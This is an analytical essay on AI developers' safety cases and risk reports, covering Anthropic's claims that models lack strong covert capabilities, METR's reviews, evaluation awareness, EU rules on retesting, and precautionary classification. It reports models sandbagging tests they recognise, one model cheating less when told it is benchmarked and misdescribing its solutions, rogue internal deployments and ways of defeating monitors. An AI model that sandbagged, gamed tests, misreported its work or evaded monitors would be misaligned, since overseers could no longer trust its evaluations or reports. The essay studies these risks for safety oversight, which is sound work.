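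Some of Anthropic's argument does not depend on Claim 1. When Anthropic deliberately trained misaligned models, it found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But it used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and said in April that this significantly limited what the results could show about the much more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many difficult things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so. Like Claim 1, this is a claim about what models cannot do, and it would need its own evidence.

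### From the pilot report to the August rating

Anthropic has assumed some limit of this kind since its first report on the subject. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own safety policy. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) found strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection, and less about other harms. It analysed Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its conclusions would apply to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

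In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the limit a claim of its own, "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment", and first cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treated sabotage as a separate threat. It began with what earlier models and training would lead one to expect, then gave the results of the alignment assessment.

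Limited reliability was a fragile basis for the argument, because Anthropic was working to make its models more reliable. By April, the company judged that Mythos Preview could do many kinds of work that would take a human specialist hours or days, although it still made mistakes. The April report instead examined opaque reasoning, secret keeping, whether the model could act carefully and decisively, and the risk of sandbagging. It used tests of covert capabilities both to decide how far to trust the evidence that the model was well aligned and to estimate how likely Anthropic was to stop the model if it wasn't.

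| Report | Assumed limit | Rated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Models are unlikely to do long, reliable work without detection | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The model can't undermine the alignment assessment | Very low, but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model's deception is too weak to invalidate the evidence | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
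| Risk Report, August 2026 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low |

The August claim is broader than the February one because it covers all the oversight Anthropic relies on, not just one assessment. It is also more cautious, because it uses "unlikely" instead of "inability" and only strong capabilities would contradict it.

Anthropic's case for each new model also depends on the limits of older ones. In April, it argued that its past models weren't good enough at hiding dangerous goals to have pursued them without showing warning signs. Since no such signs had appeared, Anthropic concluded that its way of developing models probably didn't produce such goals, and that Mythos Preview was probably similar to the earlier models. It gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a larger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their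 predecessors. The August report uses much the same argument. If Anthropic were wrong about what an older model could hide, its expectations of every later model would be too optimistic.

Anthropic revised the April report within three days. It changed the section on secret keeping to refer to "our evaluations" instead of one particular evaluation. It also clarified that some of its statements about future risks concerned failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every way a future model might be misaligned. The second change makes those statements easier to defend but less reassuring, because a model with strong covert capabilities might fail in a way nobody has seen.

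In June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of Mythos 5's system card, which had described the model's alignment risk as "low", to match the "very low" in the main text. By August, it had raised the official rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

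According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its claims implied a very low risk from the pathways it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz would have done the same, and points out that Claim 8 already rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The overall risk includes that one, so its rating could hardly be lower than "low". The incidents had given Anthropic reason to doubt its ability to notice misconduct, including by models that made no effort to hide it. The higher rating doesn't mean that Anthropic had found a model with strong covert capabilities.

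### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. For Opus 4.6, METR received the unredacted report and wrote two reviews. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered the February 11 version, and the second covered a version that Anthropic shared on March 3. In the second, METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the March 3 version.

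METR had much less material when it reviewed the August argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

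Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether the evidence it describes supports its conclusions and whether it overlooks something, but they can't check whether the tests of covert capabilities worked as described or whether the logs contain misconduct that the company missed. Anthropic's late discovery of a fourth intrusion showed that it could miss such misconduct.

METR had far better access when it reviewed a different part of the August report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the removed information.

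METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic held that they had not. A reader could similarly accept the "low" rating for misalignment because a catastrophe would be difficult to cause, without being convinced that the models lack strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts the value of the evidence for it.

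Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for this report and recommends that it do so next time.

### Tests that a model might recognise

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of them, and failing would then be its safest option. Such a failure can't settle the matter because, as Mahran's theorem on models that imitate weaker ones shows in general, the evaluator has to assume that the model was cooperating. In most inability arguments, that assumption is separate from the ability being tested, but these tests are partly meant to measure the model's ability to deceive its testers.

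Deliberately failing a test may also be much easier than the behaviour Anthropic is worried about. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging needs far fewer steps of unwritten reasoning than escaping human control does. A model that can't plan a long deception internally could still recognise a test and give a poor answer. Its low score might then come partly from inability and partly from sandbagging, and the testers couldn't tell how much came from each.

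Anthropic replies that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment assessment, which it says it has stress-tested against this problem. It also has evidence from tools that examine its models' internal activity, which Mowshowitz finds somewhat reassuring. The objection applies less to this evidence than it would to another behavioural test, because a model may be able to control its answers without controlling the internal activity that produces them. Anthropic still lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

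Mowshowitz thinks recognising a test could undermine the assessment "quite a bit", and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A model with something to hide has a strong reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, which a well-aligned model mostly lacks. Measuring the effect on ordinary models might therefore greatly underestimate it in dangerously misaligned ones, where it matters most.

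Anthropic has since published figures on how often awareness of a test affects its models' choices. In its audits, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look inside the model for signs that it regards the situation as a test, and a judge scores how clearly those signs are connected to something the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for earlier models were 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

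These figures show that awareness is common and seems to be increasing, but not whether it makes the models look safer than they are. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a risk because it thinks nothing real is at stake, as models did in Anthropic's new hacking exercise.

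Research at OpenAI suggests that safety tests can make models look worse than they do in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

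When Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents only that they were being evaluated, the results did not change significantly. But telling them the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. Recording what models think a test measures may therefore be more informative than counting how often they notice a test.

The OpenAI findings support Anthropic's assessment of how its models behave more than they support Claim 1. Hsu and Arnesen measured whether agents acted safely, so a model that guessed the purpose of the test and wanted to look safe would do well. In a test of covert capabilities, a high score means that the model is good at hiding things, so such a model would do badly, and its developer would count the result as evidence of inability.

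*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told it was in a benchmark. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, the model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

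In the OpenAI experiment, announcing an evaluation changed little. peralice's result may differ because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about an evaluation's purpose does change behaviour. The OpenAI experiment also used different models and tasks. peralice describes the work as very tentative. It took only a couple of days, and this comparison used a single environment.

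On a wider set of tempting environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice read some of the runs more closely, Fable 5.2 turned out to have misdescribed its own solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have a flaw. peralice tentatively thinks the model lies and exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly in environments it can recognise as traps.

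Fable 5.2 hid its conduct poorly, since one person found the false descriptions within days. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of strong covert capabilities. It does show selective behaviour that the previous version had hardly shown, and it concerns one of the four weaknesses that Anthropic cited in August. Four days before the experiment, peralice had published a post about how often models keep cheating even when a test is obvious.

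## When a limit must be tested again

In August, Anthropic claimed that its models lacked strong covert capabilities, based on the models it had on July 15, 2026. Within four months it had released Claude Fable 5.2, which the claim did not cover. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance how long it may rely on a test and which events should require a new one sooner. European rules and Anthropic's policy address this, but neither sets a figure for how far below a threshold a model has to be.

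### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks, including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

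Developers who sign the Code agree to use elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. They must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in each risk scenario, and their tools and harnesses must match those that customers are likely to use. A test on a bare harness would fail this requirement if customers already had a better one, as OpenAI's customers did when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

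Testers must have enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 working days for most risks. They also need a budget for long runs and repeats, and engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation duty with what eight developers reported. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests.

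The Code also requires a "safety margin", which need only be "appropriate". Developers divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. When they judge whether the risk is acceptable, they have to allow for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, safeguards that might fail, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. Past accuracy is probably the most useful of these because a developer can calculate it. If its earlier test scores turned out to be 15 points too low, it has a reason to leave a margin of at least 15 points this time.

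Before releasing a model, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues asked for much the same thing when they reviewed DeepMind's safety case. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the explanation. The table pairs the Code's examples of such grounds with similar cases.

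| Ground for an update | A case of this kind |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed has occurred | A hacking score passes a level named in the report |
| The model gets more training, new tools or a larger computing budget | GPT-6.2 Astra's score rises from 70% to 100% with an adapted harness |
| People start using the model differently | A coding assistant starts running research projects |
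| This model or a similar one causes a serious incident or near miss | Claude models break into real companies during tests |
| New evidence or better methods cast doubt on the tests | Project Naptime raises GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% |

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time". Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models whose abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. The six-month rule may therefore not apply when outsiders find better ways to use an unchanged model, and a new assessment then depends on the developer noticing those methods.

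A developer can also skip parts of the process by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. If the older model no longer counts as safe, the developer has up to six months to find another comparison or assess the newer model fully. During that time, the newer model's assumed limit could depend on a comparison that the developer no longer believes.

The Code lists a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read among the changes that the AI Office may need to know about. Korbak and colleagues asked for such reports in 2025, and Constantin points out that the Code turns their request into a filing with a regulator. OpenAI's Astra is an obvious candidate for one.

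### Anthropic's intervals and its lost buffer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination.

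These deadlines apply to reports, whereas earlier versions of the policy set intervals for tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment every three months. The policy then changed to require a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements made since a model's main training, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic said the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

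The policy's first year supports that complaint. Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. A short interval between tests can therefore weaken the evidence it is meant to keep current, if testers spend the time repeating a poor test.

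The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the model tested and a dangerous one. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. By May 2025, the policy required only that a model's capabilities be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For misaligned models, that argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

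A sixfold buffer in effective compute runs out sooner when progress is faster. The current policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute a year, threefold from computing power and threefold from efficiency. At that rate, the buffer would last about ten months. If the pace doubled, to a factor of 81 a year, it would last only five. A six-month testing interval covers a threefold increase at the normal pace but a ninefold one at the doubled pace, so a model could use up the whole buffer between two tests. Unlike a fixed calendar interval, one based on effective compute shortens automatically as progress speeds up.

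### Dynamic safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in industries with a longer history of safety cases, engineers begin the document during development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. They trace the formal practice to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise AI safety cases, including the UK template for inability arguments, for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release, arguing that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it did not crash in tests.

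Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for AI in 2024. Each assumption in the argument gets an indicator, which is a measurement with a set limit, and the developer reviews the argument if the measurement passes that limit. For the assumption that a model cannot plan an attack without writing the plan down, the indicator might be its score on new problems that it must answer immediately. If the score passes the limit, the developer can no longer rely on that assumption or on any conclusion that depends on it, and has to strengthen the evidence, add a safeguard or restrict the model.

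This method has two important weaknesses. Developers can attach indicators only to assumptions they have written down. Anthropic, for example, would not have thought to check whether its test machines were offline, because it believed they were. An indicator can also stop working, as Think Fast did once Astra had solved too much of it, so a developer should treat a score at the top of the scale as a breach.

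### A worked example

The hacking developer's model solved 43% of its exercises with 50 million tokens per attempt, 17 points below the 60% threshold. Suppose the developer finished testing on December 1, 2026. Its entry for this limit might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | With up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the model solves fewer than 60% of the exercises |
| Evidence | A best score of 43% on 100 exercises, after trying several harnesses and fine-tuning, with filters off |
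| Margin | 17 points |
| Triggers | Anyone reaches 50%; users often exceed 50 million tokens; the developer changes the weights or tools; the model attacks a real system |
| Expiry | June 1, 2027 |

The expiry date depends on how quickly the margin shrinks. Subtracting the ten-point uncertainty of a 100-exercise test from the 17-point margin leaves seven points. Suppose that after the developer released its previous models, the best scores outsiders got from them rose by about one point a month as people built better harnesses. At that rate, the seven points would last until July 1. The developer chooses June 1 to fit the Code's six-month rule, and must start retesting in early May because the tests take 20 working days.

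Testing the model on 400 exercises instead of 100 would halve the uncertainty to five points and leave enough margin for a year. The developer would have to weigh the cost of a larger test now against the cost of repeating the test sooner.

Now suppose an outside team reports a score of 52% in March. Allowing for the same ten-point uncertainty, the true figure could be 62%, so the developer can no longer say the model is below 60%. The limit lapses in March, months before its expiry date. The entry should also specify what happens during the retest, such as restricting hacking requests to approved customers. Otherwise people would keep using the model for weeks without a valid argument that it is safe.

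*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes similar timing problems at a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its products. The company needs time to respond after it detects a problem, and the agent's capabilities may grow during the period that the safety claim covers. Withdrawing the agent would also not remove its code from robots that customers already have, so an expiry date can limit future harm but does not address work that a model has already done.

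Triggers will sometimes raise false alarms. If a developer checks ten indicators every month, and each has a 1% chance of a false breach, it should expect about one false alarm a year. That seems tolerable if a breach leads to a few days of checking, but much less so if every breach takes the product off the market. The developer could investigate after the first breach and restrict the model only if a second test confirms the breach, though it should restrict the model without waiting for a second test when the breach is an attack on a real system.

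### Reviewing companies between releases

Most of these triggers depend on the developer noticing and reporting its own problems. An outside reviewer can help, but may still have to trust the company. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, relied both on evidence that the model was below a level METR considered dangerous and on assurances from OpenAI. Outsiders can repeat a test to check whether a model is below such a level, but they usually need the company's help to check an assurance. An assurance can also become false without any change that outsiders can see, so each one needs a date and a promise to report changes.

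METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered companies instead of a single release, and assessed the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

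METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down. This conclusion applied only at the time of the assessment, and METR expected the limit to weaken substantially within months.

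METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and modelling adversaries than at software tasks with easily checked results. It also found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard problems, based partly on METR's own tests and partly on information about the models' architecture. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look readable.

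A METR researcher inside Anthropic, standing in for a model, could defeat the existing monitors with modest effort, but also monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion depended on models having to write their plans down. Six months later, Astra could do much more reasoning without writing, which weakened that part of the argument for at least one company. A reviewer who looked only at public releases might have noticed the change then, but would have missed any earlier internal model with the same ability.

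The review had limits. METR let companies withdraw silently before they approved any of their private information for publication, so readers could not have told whether an absent company had refused to take part or had withdrawn after METR found something. Companies could also remove private details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. However, companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

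### When a developer can no longer assert the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently when their tests could no longer support a limit on what a model could do. OpenAI slowed and restricted Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic looked for other evidence that its limit still held. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, although the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains.

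Anthropic had anticipated this problem in February, when it said that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain limit, because the extra work gets done even if people disagree about the test.

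On November 10, five days after METR published its doubts about Anthropic's assessment of the July models, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one.

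The distinction may affect whether outside review is required. Anthropic's policy requires it when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, that duty may not apply. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which the company describes as "no hard commitments". A developer can therefore acknowledge that a limit no longer holds without being required to do much in response.

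### Acting before anyone has shown the ability

Under precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having a dangerous ability until the developer can show otherwise. The argument for this is that missing a dangerous ability is worse than adding safeguards to a harmless model. Suppose it is 100 times as bad. If the probability that the model has the ability is *p*, the safeguards are worth adding when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. The developer would need to be about 99% sure that the model lacks the ability before relying on that limit, and few of the tests in use can justify that much confidence.

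The EU Code partly adopts this approach. Its introduction recognises the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. More importantly, developers must act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, though they do not have to classify every uncertain model as dangerous.

Developers object that the rule would restrict many models unnecessarily. If 50 models each have a 2% chance of a dangerous ability, the rule would restrict all 50, and about 49 of those restrictions would be unnecessary. Researchers and companies would lose useful tools, and staff might start to treat the classification as a formality. Developers can reduce these harms by restricting only the dangerous uses. OpenAI's plan for Astra, for example, let most customers use the model without its full hacking abilities. A less burdensome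 safeguard is worth using on weaker evidence of danger, so the decision also depends on which precautions are available.

Competition makes stronger precautions harder to adopt. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a weaker one to careful testing or restricted access. Anthropic itself accepted some competitive disadvantage on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

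If a developer restricts a model under a precautionary classification because its tests are too weak to rule out an ability, repeating those tests cannot justify lifting the restriction. The developer should say what evidence would be enough, such as the model still failing a harder set of exercises after fine-tuning, and when it will collect that evidence. Without such a plan, the developer may eventually lift the restriction under commercial pressure, without any better evidence about the model than it had at the start.
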